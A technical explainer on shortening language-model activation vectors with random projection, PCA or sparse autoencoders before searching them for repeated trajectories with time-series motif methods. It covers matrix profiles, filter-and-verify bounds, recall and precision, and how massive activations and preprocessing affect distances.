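# Reducing the dimension of neural network activations before searching them for repeated trajectories

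## What is being searched for, and why the vectors are shortened first

Motif search, a technique from time-series mining, finds shapes that recur in long recordings such as seismograms, heartbeats and factory sensor logs, without needing a description of them in advance. A neural network that processes text also produces a recording, because it computes a long list of numbers at every word, so motif search can in principle find computations that the network repeats. The difficulty is that a language model's lists contain thousands of numbers, whereas a seismometer records at most a handful at a time. Researchers who analyse recordings from language models therefore often reduce each list to a few dozen numbers first.

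### From a text to a trajectory

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, a stack of layers then revises these lists. Each layer adds an update to every token's list, and the part of the layer called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The result after each layer is a table with one row per token and d columns, where d is the model's width (Farid, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, 2026). Each row is an activation vector, although *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) uses "activation" for a single entry in the table. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096 (*Command-V*, 2025), so a text of a thousand tokens produces 32 tables,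 each with a thousand rows and 4,096 columns.

Reading one layer's table from top to bottom gives a path through a space of d dimensions, with one step per token. Following one token up through the layers gives another path. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call the first path horizontal and the second vertical, and point out that the rule of motion changes at every step of the vertical path because each layer has its own weights. Repetition over the course of a text occurs along the horizontal path, so "trajectory" here always means that path.

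A trajectory can return to an earlier point without the model being in the same state. The next token depends on all the preceding text, which only grows, so a model generating text never strictly returns to an earlier state. Only the part of the state that belongs to recent tokens recurs, as Farid notes for models stuck in a loop.

### Windows, motifs and the matrix profile

Single activation vectors make poor units of comparison. Jaca and colleagues found that distances between individual vectors were noisy and tracked differences in meaning badly, apparently because each vector mostly encodes what is local to its own token. For part of their analysis they compared stretches of 16 tokens instead, and got similar results with 8 and 32. Time-series mining works with stretches from the start. A window is a run of m consecutive activation vectors, and the distance between the window starting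 at token i and the window starting at token j comes from lining them up, first token against first and second against second, and adding the squared distances:

D²(i, j) = |x(i) − x(j)|² + |x(i+1) − x(j+1)|² + … + |x(i+m−1) − x(j+m−1)|²

Here x(i) is the activation vector at token i. Tokens are matched by position, so one extra word in the middle of the second passage pairs every later token with the wrong one. The distance can then be large even though the two passages run in parallel.

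A motif is a pair or set of non-overlapping windows that are unusually close under this distance. "Unusually close" has two standard definitions in the literature. Lin, Keogh and colleagues, in *Finding Motifs in Time Series* (2002), fix a range R and call two windows a match if their distance is at most R. Their most significant motif is the window with the most matches. The next is the window with the most matches among those more than 2R from the first, so that the two motifs share no members. Yeh (2018), in *Towards a Near Universal Time Series Data Mining Tool*, defines the motif as the closest pair of windows in the whole series, which requires no range.

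Both definitions fail without a rule against trivial matches. The window most similar to a given one usually starts one or two steps to its left or right, and is similar only because it covers nearly the same stretch. Lin and colleagues discard a match if every window starting between the two is within R of the given one, so a second occurrence counts only once the series has moved away and come back. Yeh uses a cruder rule, ignoring everything in an exclusion zone of m/2 positions on either side of each window.

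The width of this zone matters for language models because they sometimes get stuck in loops. Suppose a model keeps repeating a six-token phrase and the windows are 32 tokens long. The first near-perfect match outside Yeh's zone starts 18 tokens after the original window and overlaps it by 14 tokens. To rule out overlapping windows, the zone has to be widened to the full length m.

Yeh's dissertation is mainly about the matrix profile, a way of storing the result of such a search. For each window, the matrix profile holds the distance to its nearest neighbour outside the exclusion zone, and a companion list records where that neighbour starts. The closest pair of windows has the two lowest values, which are equal because each window is the other's nearest neighbour. Windows with high values resemble nothing else in the series.

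The matrix profile needs no threshold, which helps because a good one can be hard to guess. Yeh gives an example from ten days of readings from a data centre's cooling machines, in which a threshold of 0.6 returned no matches for the first five days and 108 for the next five, although the two halves look much alike. Yeh's distance differs from the plain sum above only in that it first rescales every window to mean zero and unit variance.

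### Three ways to shorten a vector

Random linear projection multiplies every activation vector by the same random k × d matrix, which reduces each vector from d numbers to k. The matrix does not depend on the data, and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma bounds how much the distances among a finite set of points are likely to change.

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a sample of activation vectors varies most, and keeps each vector's coordinates along the first k of these. The result depends on the sample, and the method discards directions with little variation even if a motif depends on them.

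A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to represent an activation vector as a few active features from a large dictionary. A decoder can then approximately rebuild the vector from those features. The dictionary usually has more entries than the vector has numbers, so storing only the active features is what saves space.

### What the search costs

For one million tokens, a width of 4,096 and two bytes per number, one layer's activation vectors fill 1,000,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 8.2 GB. The vectors from all 32 layers of a model like Llama 3.1 8B fill about 262 GB. There are nearly a million windows, and hence about 5×10¹¹ pairs of them. Computing the distance for one pair from scratch takes m × 4,096 multiplications, where m is the window length in tokens. With windows of 32 tokens, computing it for every pair takes about 6.6×10¹⁶ multiplications.

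Most of this is repeated work. The pair of windows starting at i+1 and j+1 shares all but one of its aligned token pairs with the pair starting at i and j, so the new distance follows from the old one by taking away a term and adding another:

D²(i+1, j+1) = D²(i, j) − |x(i) − x(j)|² + |x(i+m) − x(j+m)|²

Yeh derives the rule for series with one number per step, using products instead of squared differences, and the same algebra holds for vectors. The rule moves down a diagonal of a grid with i along one side and j along the other, and a program that finishes one diagonal before starting the next needs to store only the last m terms. The amount of computation then doesn't depend on the window length.

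Yeh shows how much time reducing computation in this way can save, using the example of a boiler that reports its pressure once a minute for a year. Comparing all week-long windows by brute force requires about 133 billion distance calculations, which would take 153.8 days at a ten-thousandth of a second each, while Yeh's method takes 1.2 hours.

With activations the width remains. Each new term costs 4,096 multiplications, and 5×10¹¹ pairs make about 2×10¹⁵. Reducing every vector to k = 64 numbers divides each figure that depends on width by 64:

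| One layer, one million tokens | Full space (d = 4,096) | Reduced space (k = 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 8.2 GB | 128 MB |
| Window pairs | 5×10¹¹ | 5×10¹¹ |
| Multiplications, windows of 32 tokens, no reuse | 6.6×10¹⁶ | 1×10¹⁵ |
| Multiplications with reuse along diagonals | 2×10¹⁵ | 3.2×10¹³ |

The projection adds 2.6×10¹¹ multiplications, less than one per cent of the number needed for the search. SAE features take a little more storage because a program must also record which features are active. With 64 active features per token, and two extra bytes to store each feature's index in the dictionary, the million tokens take 256 MB.

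Whether the reduction is worthwhile depends on the machine and the length of the text. A processor core doing 10¹⁰ multiplications a second would take 57 hours to search the layer at full width and 53 minutes after reduction. An accelerator sustaining 10¹⁴ a second would finish the full-width search in about 20 seconds, so there would be little reason to shorten the vectors for a single layer and a million tokens. But the work grows with the square of the text's length. At a hundred million tokens, the same accelerator would take 57 hours per layer, and repeating the search on scrambled data for comparison would add to that.

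### Searches for repetition so far

Hardly any published work reduces the dimension of activation vectors and then searches the result for repeated windows. Several recent studies do only one of these steps, and the closest use recurrence plots.

A recurrence plot is a square grid with one row and one column per token. A cell carries a mark if the activation vectors of its two tokens are closer than some threshold. A diagonal line of m marks means that m successive tokens in one place each lie close to their counterparts in another, so every such line is a pair of close windows. Two windows can also be close without forming an unbroken line, because one pair of tokens farther apart than the threshold breaks the line even if the summed distance stays small. The recurrence rate is the share of cells that carry a mark. *Unidimensional and Multidimensional Methods for Recurrence Quantification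 Analysis with crqa* (2020) defines this measure and others based on the lengths of diagonal and vertical lines.

Jaca and colleagues drew such plots for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a chain-of-thought model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The model has 28 layers and a width of 1,536, and it always chose the most probable next token. They measured cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. They adjusted the threshold for each plot to fix the recurrence rate at 0.03 in one set of plots and 0.05 in another. They worked on the full vectors and describe no reduction step.

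After the first layer, the plots consist mostly of isolated marks. In deeper layers, many short diagonals of varying length appear. Jaca and colleagues attribute them to the vectors taking on components related to the content of the text, which keeps passages similar for longer. They did not trace individual diagonals back to the passages that produced them, but they did look up the text behind stripes and grids in the plots and found numbered lists of suggestions and recommendations written to a repeated template. Square blocks along the main diagonal often coincided with stretches on one subject. These blocks are the trivial matches described on the previous pages, in which neighbouring tokens resemble one another because they are neighbours.

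The short diagonals are weaker evidence of repetition than they look, because a fixed recurrence rate guarantees marks whether or not anything repeats. In a text of 3,000 tokens, a rate of 0.03 marks about 135,000 of the 4.5 million pairs. If the marks fell independently, about 120 runs of three or more would line up by chance. Neighbouring activation vectors are not independent, which makes chance runs even more common. The contrast between the first and last layers suggests that chance does not fully explain the diagonals in the deeper layers. But Jaca and colleagues offer the plots as a qualitative picture, and they were looking for signs of chaos, which is expected to produce broken diagonals. The templates and lists are stronger evidence because their repetition is visible in the text itself.

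Pham, Jafari and Salim (2026), in *Is my model “mind blurting”?*, measure recurrence in reasoning models as an alternative to judging the reasoning by response length. Their measures include determinism, the share of marks in a recurrence plot that lie on diagonal lines, and laminarity, the share that lie on vertical lines. According to *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), these measures show how often a model revisits its states. They describe a whole trajectory, whereas a motif search has to identify which two passages match.

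Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, come closest to shortening vectors before comparing them, though they work with a model's outputs rather than its activations. Their vector at each token lists the log-probability of every possible next token, about 10⁵ numbers, and they compare every pair of vectors from about 10⁴ tokens. They made this more than ten times faster by shrinking the vocabulary and merging steps of the calculation on the graphics processor.

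They also joined successive vectors into windows and saw almost no change in the correlation dimension, a measure of how quickly the number of close pairs grows as the threshold rises. This result is not evidence against using windows in a motif search, because windows can change which pairs are close without changing how quickly their number grows.

Other studies reduce activations but do not search them for repeated trajectories. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps 32 randomly chosen numbers out of 1,024 in each of four layers and treats them like channels of a brain recording, over 256 generated tokens. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) selects the units that best separate repetitive from ordinary text, projects their activations into a low-dimensional chart, and follows a text through it token by token.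 In the paper's example, the trajectory moves from ordinary generation into a region of repetition and stays there. The chart was built using labelled examples of repetition, so it could not have revealed a kind that nobody had labelled.

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, report a "dynamical motif" in recurrent networks of 50 to 200 units, whose states they project onto two or three principal components. They use "motif" in a different sense than we do here, to mean a mechanism in which noise pushes the network around a closed orbit with slow and fast stretches. They found it by reverse-engineering trained networks, and it also appears in networks trained on other tasks.

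## Deciding what counts as a motif that survives

Whether a motif survives reduction depends on how the researcher defines a motif, because a projection can preserve one kind and destroy others. Two windows might count as a motif if they lie close together in all d dimensions, if they lie close together in only some of them, or if the network carries out the same computation in both.

Suppose three windows, each one token long, have the activations A = (0, 0, 1), B = (1, 1, −1) and C = (9, 0, −4), and the rest of the network uses only the sign of the third number.

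| Pair | Squared distance, full space | First coordinate only | Second only | Third only | Sign of third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | different |
| A and C | 106 | 81 | 0 | 25 | different |
| B and C | 74 | 64 | 1 | 9 | same |

A and B are closest in the full space, A and C agree exactly in the second coordinate, and B and C are the only pair the network treats alike. Projecting onto the first coordinate makes A and B the closest pair, which is right for the full space but wrong for the other two purposes. Projecting onto the second makes A and C the closest pair. Projecting onto the third, which the network uses, still fails to find B and C, because A and B are closer there even though they lie on opposite sides of zero.

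A lost motif meets the chosen definition, but the search in the reduced space doesn't return it. An invented motif is a match that the search returns but that doesn't meet the definition. If the aim is to find pairs that are close in the full space, projecting onto the second coordinate loses the pair A and B and invents the pair A and C. If the aim is to find agreement in a single coordinate, the same result is correct.

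### Distance, subspaces and computation

Closeness in the full space is the easiest to check, because a program can compute it from the activation vectors alone, but it depends on the choice of distance. Jaca and colleagues note that spaces of this kind have no canonical distance, and they used several, including dynamic time warping, which stretches one passage to line it up with another. Most guarantees about projections concern Euclidean distance, so the summed squared distance D² remains the measure here.

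People who record many channels often look for motifs in a subspace. Yeh argues that searching every channel will generally fail, since usually only some of the channels take part in a pattern. In Yeh's example, a planted motif occupies two of three channels. A search that counts only one or two channels finds it, but in a search over all three, the irrelevant channel causes the closest pair to appear in an effectively random place.

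For activation vectors, closeness in some subspace is too weak a criterion for a motif. Subtracting one window of m tokens from another gives m vectors, which span at most m dimensions, and the two windows are identical in every direction perpendicular to that span. With 32 tokens and a width of 4,096, any two windows therefore match exactly in a subspace of at least 4,064 dimensions. Yeh avoids this problem by choosing only among the recorded channels. For activations, a subspace motif is meaningful only if the researcher fixes the subspace before searching or requires many windows to share it.

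The distance between two activation vectors is a poor guide to how differently a model will process them. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) moved the activation vectors of Pythia-410M, a small open language model, by equal distances, either rotating each vector in a random direction or changing only its length. The vectors were typically 15 to 25 units long. Moving them by one unit in each of eight middle layers raised the model's prediction loss by 0.368 for rotations and 0.009 for changes of length, a 42.9-fold difference. But at five units, changes of length reduced accuracy on subject–verb agreement by 20.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for rotations. Giving direction more weight in the distance measure would therefore help with one task and hurt with the other. The pattern also differed in models that use RMSNorm,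 the normalisation scheme in the Llama models.

Even among random displacements, the effect depends on direction. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports that the effect of perturbing the output of an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, can vary by three orders of magnitude depending on the perturbation's direction. One possible reason is that a component that reads the vector along a single direction responds only to the part of the displacement along that direction. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) proves that displacements of equal size can therefore change a linear readout by different amounts, but it does not show that any particular model works this way.

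A feature can also be important to a network but contribute little to the distance between activations. In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues describe a small network trained to classify inputs by an easy feature and a hard one. It learned both perfectly, but in the layer before the output the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. Two inputs that differed only in the hard feature would probably be close neighbours in that layer, even though the network gave them different answers. Two systems can also trace similar shapes while following different rules of motion, and *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) offers a method for telling them apart.

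Testing for the same computation requires intervening in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a formal treatment of interchange interventions, in which a researcher runs the network on one text but replaces some of its activations with those it produced on another. If the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts, that is evidence that the replaced activations carry a variable in the algorithm. For a candidate motif, the researcher could swap the activations of the two windows and check how this affects the network's output.

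This test also needs a restriction on how the network is mapped to an algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. They found mappings that passed every interchange test on untrained language models with random weights. The problem does not arise if the mapping has to be linear. So a claim that two windows share a computation should state the algorithm and the kind of mapping allowed.

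The guarantees for projections do not cover the network's computation, so from here on, a motif is a pair of windows that are close in the full activation space, unless stated otherwise.

### Thresholds and rankings

A search can return every pair of windows within a distance R, or it can rank the pairs and return the closest few. Ceccarello and Gamper (2022) take the second approach in *Fast and Scalable Mining of Time Series Motifs with Probabilistic Guarantees*. They note that the matrix profile can miss some of the closest pairs because it records only each window's nearest neighbour. If two windows each have their nearest neighbour in a higher-ranked motif, the matrix profile doesn't record the pair they form with each other.

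Reduction affects thresholds and rankings differently. Suppose a projection has distortion ε, so that for every pair of windows the reduced distance D′ satisfies

(1 − ε)D² ≤ D′² ≤ (1 + ε)D²

A threshold search then makes mistakes only near the threshold. It returns every pair whose true squared distance is at most R²/(1 + ε) and rejects every pair beyond R²/(1 − ε).

For a ranking, what matters is how far apart the pairs are from each other. Let two pairs have true squared distances a and b, with a smaller than b. In the worst case, the projection stretches a to (1 + ε)a and shrinks b to (1 − ε)b. Their order is guaranteed only if (1 − ε)b is still larger than (1 + ε)a, which means

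b/a > (1 + ε)/(1 − ε)

The right-hand side is 1.22 at ε = 0.1, 1.86 at ε = 0.3 and 3 at ε = 0.5. If the closest pair has a squared distance of 10 and the next has 15, their ratio is 1.5, so the two pairs cannot swap at ε = 0.1 but can at ε = 0.3. Pairs that fail the condition may still keep their order, because they swap only if the projection scales a by more than b/a times the factor it applies to b.

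A long text contains so many pairs of windows that many may be only slightly farther apart than the closest pair. Ceccarello and Gamper's search, which adapts to the data, has to compute many more distances when many pairs are about as close as the top motifs.

When the gap is too small, the ranking can return the wrong pair. After reduction, that pair is still at least as close together as the true closest pair, so its original squared distance is at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the minimum, or about 22% above it at ε = 0.1.

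### Filter and verify

These errors need not affect the final result if the search uses the reduced space only to rule out pairs. This requires that the reduced distance D′ never exceed the true distance D for any pair. Any pair within R in the full space is then also within R in the reduced space, so a search with threshold R cannot miss it. The search may also return pairs that are far apart in the full space, but computing the true distance for each candidate removes them.

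Seidl and Kriegel (1998), in *Optimal Multi-Step k-Nearest Neighbor Search*, call this condition the lower-bounding property. They credit its use in threshold searches to Faloutsos, Ranganathan and Manolopoulos (1994), who used truncated lists of Fourier coefficients as the reduced vectors in *Fast Subsequence Matching in Time-Series Databases*. Dropping coordinates satisfies the condition because a coordinate can only add to the squared distance. Projecting onto any set of perpendicular unit vectors satisfies it for the same reason. For windows converted to strings of symbols, a measure called MINDIST gives a similar bound.

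Here is an example with four windows of two tokens, in which each activation vector has two numbers and the projection keeps only the first:

- P = (0, 0), (0, 0)
- Q = (2, 0), (1, 1)
- S = (1, 5), (0, 5)
- T = (9, 0), (8, 0)

| Pair | Squared distance, reduced space | Squared distance, full space |
|---|---|---|
| P and S | 1 | 51 |
| Q and S | 2 | 43 |
| P and Q | 5 | 6 |
| Q and T | 98 | 99 |
| S and T | 128 | 178 |
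| P and T | 145 | 145 |

If a motif is any pair with a squared distance of at most 8, P and Q form the only motif. Ranking in the reduced space puts P and S first, although their true squared distance is 51. Filter-and-verify takes the three pairs whose reduced squared distance is at most 8, computes their true squared distances (51, 43 and 6), and keeps only P and Q, whose distance is 6.

Stopping after the filter would return all three pairs, two of which are false matches. Keeping only the two closest candidates would drop P and Q before the check, so the check could not recover them.

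Rescaling can also break the method. Researchers often multiply projected vectors by a constant so that distances are correct on average, which makes some of them too large. In the example, the usual correction for keeping half the coordinates doubles the reduced squared distances. The reduced squared distance between P and Q is then 10, above the threshold of 8, so the search returns nothing. If the distortion is at most ε for every pair, raising the filter's squared threshold to (1 + ε)R² fixes this. Scaling each reduced vector to unit length is harder to correct for, because the scaling factor differs from vector to vector.

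Filter-and-verify can also find the closest pairs without a threshold. Seidl and Kriegel's method, designed to find one object's nearest neighbours, takes candidates in order of reduced distance and computes their true distances. It stops when the next reduced distance exceeds the largest true distance among the neighbours it is keeping. In the example, if we want only the closest pair, the best true value falls from 51 to 43 to 6, and the search stops because the next reduced value is 98. A million windows give too many pairs to sort, but a program can take them in any order and compute a true distance only when the reduced distance is below the best true distance found so far.

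The order affects how many candidates must be checked. Seidl and Kriegel reduced colour histograms of 12,100 images from 64 numbers each to 12 using the Karhunen–Loève transform, which is essentially principal component analysis. To find the eight images nearest to a given one, their method checked 172 candidates on average. An older method checked 1,257 because it fixed its threshold after looking at only the first eight candidates.

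For activations, verifying candidates can take more computation than the filter saves. Checking a candidate from scratch takes m times as many multiplications, where m is the window length in tokens, as a full-space search needs per pair when it reuses work along diagonals. The filter therefore saves work only if fewer than about one pair in m passes it, or 3% for windows of 32 tokens.

### Recall and precision

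Recall is the share of true motifs that a search returns, and precision is the share of returned matches that are true motifs. Lost motifs lower recall and invented motifs lower precision. For the four windows above, with P and Q as the only true motif, the scores are:

| Search | Pairs returned | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest pair in the reduced space | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold in the reduced space, unchecked | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
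| Two closest candidates, then checked | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Threshold after rescaling, then checked | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Filter-and-verify | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a search must return exactly as many pairs as there are true pairs, its recall and precision are equal, because it returns one false pair for each true pair it misses.

Ceccarello and Gamper's method shows how much computation high recall can require without a lower bound. It takes the dot product of each window with several random vectors, rounds the results, and computes true distances only for pairs of windows whose rounded results all match. It repeats this with other random vectors until the chance of missing any given top motif is at most δ, so the expected recall is at least 1 − δ. They work through a simpler version with fixed settings on a recording of an insect feeding. With six random vectors at a time, ten repetitions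 require about 880,000 distance calculations and find the third-closest pair with a probability of only 0.24. Two hundred repetitions raise the probability to 0.99 but require 17 million calculations, about a tenth of all pairs.

Scoring a search also requires a rule for when a returned window matches a true one, since the two may start a few tokens apart. Van Wesenbeeck, Yurtman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Motif Sets in Time Series*, divide the length two windows share by the total length they cover, and require a result above one half. For two windows of 32 tokens, this allows a shift of up to 10 tokens. Because true motifs do not overlap, a returned window can match at most one. A pair should count as a match only if both of its windows match.

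Precision also depends on how complete the list of true motifs is. Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues give the example of a calibration signal that recurs in a heart recording. A search may find this signal before the heartbeats, and the match is real even if the list contains only heartbeats. The researchers therefore let users exclude whole groups of unlisted matches from the precision score. A test with planted motifs can have the same problem, counting genuine repetitions in the surrounding text as errors. An exhaustive full-space search avoids this by listing every pair that meets the definition.

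## Preparing activation sequences before any projection

Reading a different layer, dropping each text's first token or rescaling the activation vectors during preparation changes the distances between windows, and so which pairs count as motifs. The list of true motifs should therefore come from an exhaustive search of the prepared vectors. Otherwise, the effects of preparation would look like errors of the projection.

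### Massive activations

Most of these choices matter because a few coordinates take values, called massive activations, that are up to thousands of times larger than the median. Vemula (2026) notes in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* that the same coordinates take these values in every text, but only at a few tokens, most often the first.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that the first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. In nearly every model, the result is massive whatever the token is. Full stops and newlines behave similarly because, in many attention heads, they attend mostly to themselves. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that commas and common words such as "the" and "of" also attract disproportionate attention, and that tokens that do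 so often have massive activations.

One such token can outweigh the rest of a window. If ordinary activation vectors are 50 units long and roughly perpendicular, each pair of aligned tokens adds about 5,000 to the squared distance between two windows, and 32 pairs add 160,000. Suppose one token has a value of 8,000 in a single coordinate. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports a peak of about that size in the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the aligned token has a value near zero in that coordinate, the difference adds about 64 million, 400 times as much as the 32 ordinary pairs combined. Even if both tokens have massive values, a 1% difference between them adds about 6,400, more than an ordinary pair.

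In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the share of variance along the first principal component, the direction in which activation vectors vary most. The average squared distance between two randomly drawn vectors is twice their total variance, so the same share of that distance comes from a single number per token, its coordinate along this component.

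In Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 layers numbered from 0, the share was 5% before the first layer and 59% after layer 2. It then stayed between 91% and 93% in layers 3 to 7. It was 64% after the last layer, but the model's final normalisation reduced it to 6%. In copies of the model with random weights, the share stayed at about 4 to 5%, so the concentration comes from training. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise reports that massive activations emerge within a single layer and then keep a stable direction.

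Li and Subramani's measurements appear to show that some models escape the problem. They counted how many principal components it takes to cover 90% of the variance:

| Model | Width | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |

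The largest values they found in Llama and OLMo were only about 30 to 40, but they measured only nouns, verbs and adjectives, which left out the special marker that Llama's tokenizer puts at the start of every text. Delisle and Tan included all tokens and found that one direction accounted for 97% of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B's middle layer.

Researchers disagree about whether models need massive activations. Vemula trained models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the output, to see whether massive activations would disappear from that channel, but they formed there again. In an ordinary 290-million-parameter model, however, normalising the queries and keys inside attention cut the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median from 28.3 to 6.8 with little change in prediction quality, so at least their size seems unnecessary. Removing massive activations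 from stored vectors doesn't affect the model, and matters only to a researcher looking for repetition in how the model uses these tokens.

### Which layer to read

Searching activations from early layers favours matches between identical words. Li and Subramani trained linear classifiers to recover a word's dictionary form from its activation vector. The classifiers' accuracy fell from 0.85 at the first layer to 0.61 in the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 0.86 to 0.80 in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy for grammatical features such as tense and number stayed above 0.9 throughout both models.

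A middle layer is therefore a better place to look for repetition that goes beyond wording, which fits the diagonals that Jaca and colleagues saw in deeper layers. But massive activations also dominate most in middle layers. Using the last layer does not always avoid this problem. The first component held 11% of the variance there in Pythia-1.4B, but 64% in Pythia-160M. Measuring the first component's share at each candidate layer takes little work compared with the search.

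### Dropping tokens

The simplest remedy for massive activations is to drop each text's first token. Delisle and Tan tested this on texts of up to 128 tokens, at each model's middle layer:

| Model | First component's share of variance | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
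| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In Llama, dropping the first token's vector works only if the text begins with the usual start marker, so the researcher should include the marker when running the model and drop its vector afterwards. In Pythia and Qwen, dropping the first token's vector barely helps because other tokens also have massive activations.

For such models, vector length is a better guide to which vectors to remove. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed every vector longer than five times the median length. This removed 0.8% of them and reduced the first component's share from 99.7% to 2.9% at layer 7. The cutoff needs checking at each layer. At layer 30, a cutoff of ten times the median reduced the share from 75% to 8%, but a cutoff of twenty times removed no vectors.

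Longer texts reduce the average effect because first tokens make up a smaller fraction of them. For Pythia-160M, the first component's share was 88% with 128-token chunks and 33% with 2,049-token contexts. Longer texts do not reduce the effect within windows that still contain a token with massive activations.

Dropping a token from the middle of a text leaves a gap. Closing the gap would pair later tokens with the wrong counterparts, and discarding every window that contains a gap can be wasteful. If one token in a hundred is massive and these tokens occur independently, 28% of 32-token windows contain at least one. A better option is to leave the affected pairs out of the sum and multiply the sum by m divided by the number of remaining pairs. The rule for reusing work along diagonals still applies, but it also needs a running count of the remaining pairs.

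### Centring and removing a direction

Centring means subtracting the mean activation vector from every token's vector. It leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, because the mean cancels when one vector is subtracted from another. It changes cosine distances and the result of any later scaling to unit length.

In *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, Tuomi (2026) measured the mean activation vector in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, leaving out the first 16 positions of each text. It was 33% to 44% as long as a typical activation vector. Two activation vectors that share only this mean would therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.11 to 0.19 instead of zero.

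The mean also has a function in the model. When Tuomi removed its direction at one layer during a run, about nine times as many MLP units were strongly active. The mean varies with the input. After normalisation, the mean for prose had a cosine similarity of 0.76 to 0.84 with the mean for code, and a similarity near zero with the mean for a single repeated token. Using separate means for prose and code changes the distances between prose and code windows, and may erase a real difference between them.

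Removing the first principal component is a stronger step. If v is a unit vector along that component, each centred vector x becomes x − (v·x)v. Differences along v then no longer affect any distance, and all tokens remain in the sequence.

Delisle and Tan use the same operation to repair SAEs. An SAE learns by reducing squared reconstruction error, so a direction that holds nearly all the variance dominates its training. The SAE can rebuild that direction from many combinations of features, and each training run finds a different combination. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

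Total explained variance, the usual quality score, can be high even when SAEs miss much of the variance outside the first component. For Qwen2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that component. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features reconstructed the first component in three of the models. Two such tokens can therefore share nearly all their active features even when their content is unrelated.

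They fix this by training the SAE on vectors with the first component removed and adding it back after decoding. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the first component fell by 34% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% in the other models. For an existing SAE, excluding features whose squared cosine with the first component is at least 0.01 makes the top features about as reproducible as retraining does, and removes under 4% of the dictionary.

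An SAE also needs input prepared the same way as its training data. Qwen Scope, a public set of SAEs, was trained without extremely long vectors. When Delisle and Tan applied two of its layer-7 SAEs to all tokens, the squared error was larger than if they had replaced every vector with the mean.

### Rescaling each vector

Dividing each vector by its length limits the influence of a massive token. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so no pair of tokens can add more than 4 to a sum of squared distances. A massive token paired with an ordinary one adds about 2, no more than two unrelated ordinary tokens do. But massive tokens point in nearly the same direction, so they match one another almost perfectly whatever the surrounding text. The division also discards each vector's length, which Vardhan and Teja found to matter for subject–verb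 agreement.

The model's own normalisation does something similar. LayerNorm, which Pythia uses, subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and divides the results by the coordinates' standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Llama's RMSNorm divides by the root mean square instead, without subtracting the average.

The drop from 64% to 6% in Pythia-160M comes from applying the final normalisation to the last layer's output, the only place the model applies it. That normalisation's gains may suit a middle layer badly. For a middle layer, the normalisation at the start of the next layer is a more natural choice, because the next layer's components receive its output.

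Some evidence suggests that normalising also works in middle layers. For a public GPT-2 SAE, Delisle and Tan divided the unexplained share of variance outside the first component by the unexplained share overall. The ratio was 10.9 for the original vectors and 1.03 after they centred and scaled each one. If the SAE rebuilds the first component almost exactly, these ratios imply that the component held about 91% of the variance before normalisation and 3% after.

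### Documents, positions and repeated wording

A window should stay inside one document, because one that crosses a boundary combines unrelated texts and may include a first token with massive activations. A document of L tokens has L − m + 1 windows of m tokens. If a program joins 128-token documents end to end, about a quarter of all 32-token windows cross a boundary, compared with 3% for documents of 1,000 tokens. The program can still compute distances along whole diagonals if it ignores pairs in which either window crosses a boundary. Each document should also go through the model separately, or its tokens may attend to tokens in the previous document.

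Trajectories can also match because they occur at similar positions in their documents. Delisle and Tan used linear regression to predict the logarithm of a token's position from its activation vector, in texts of up to 128 tokens. Across eight models, the predictions explained 92% to 99% of the variance in log position. After the first principal component was removed from the activations, they still explained 68% to 95%.

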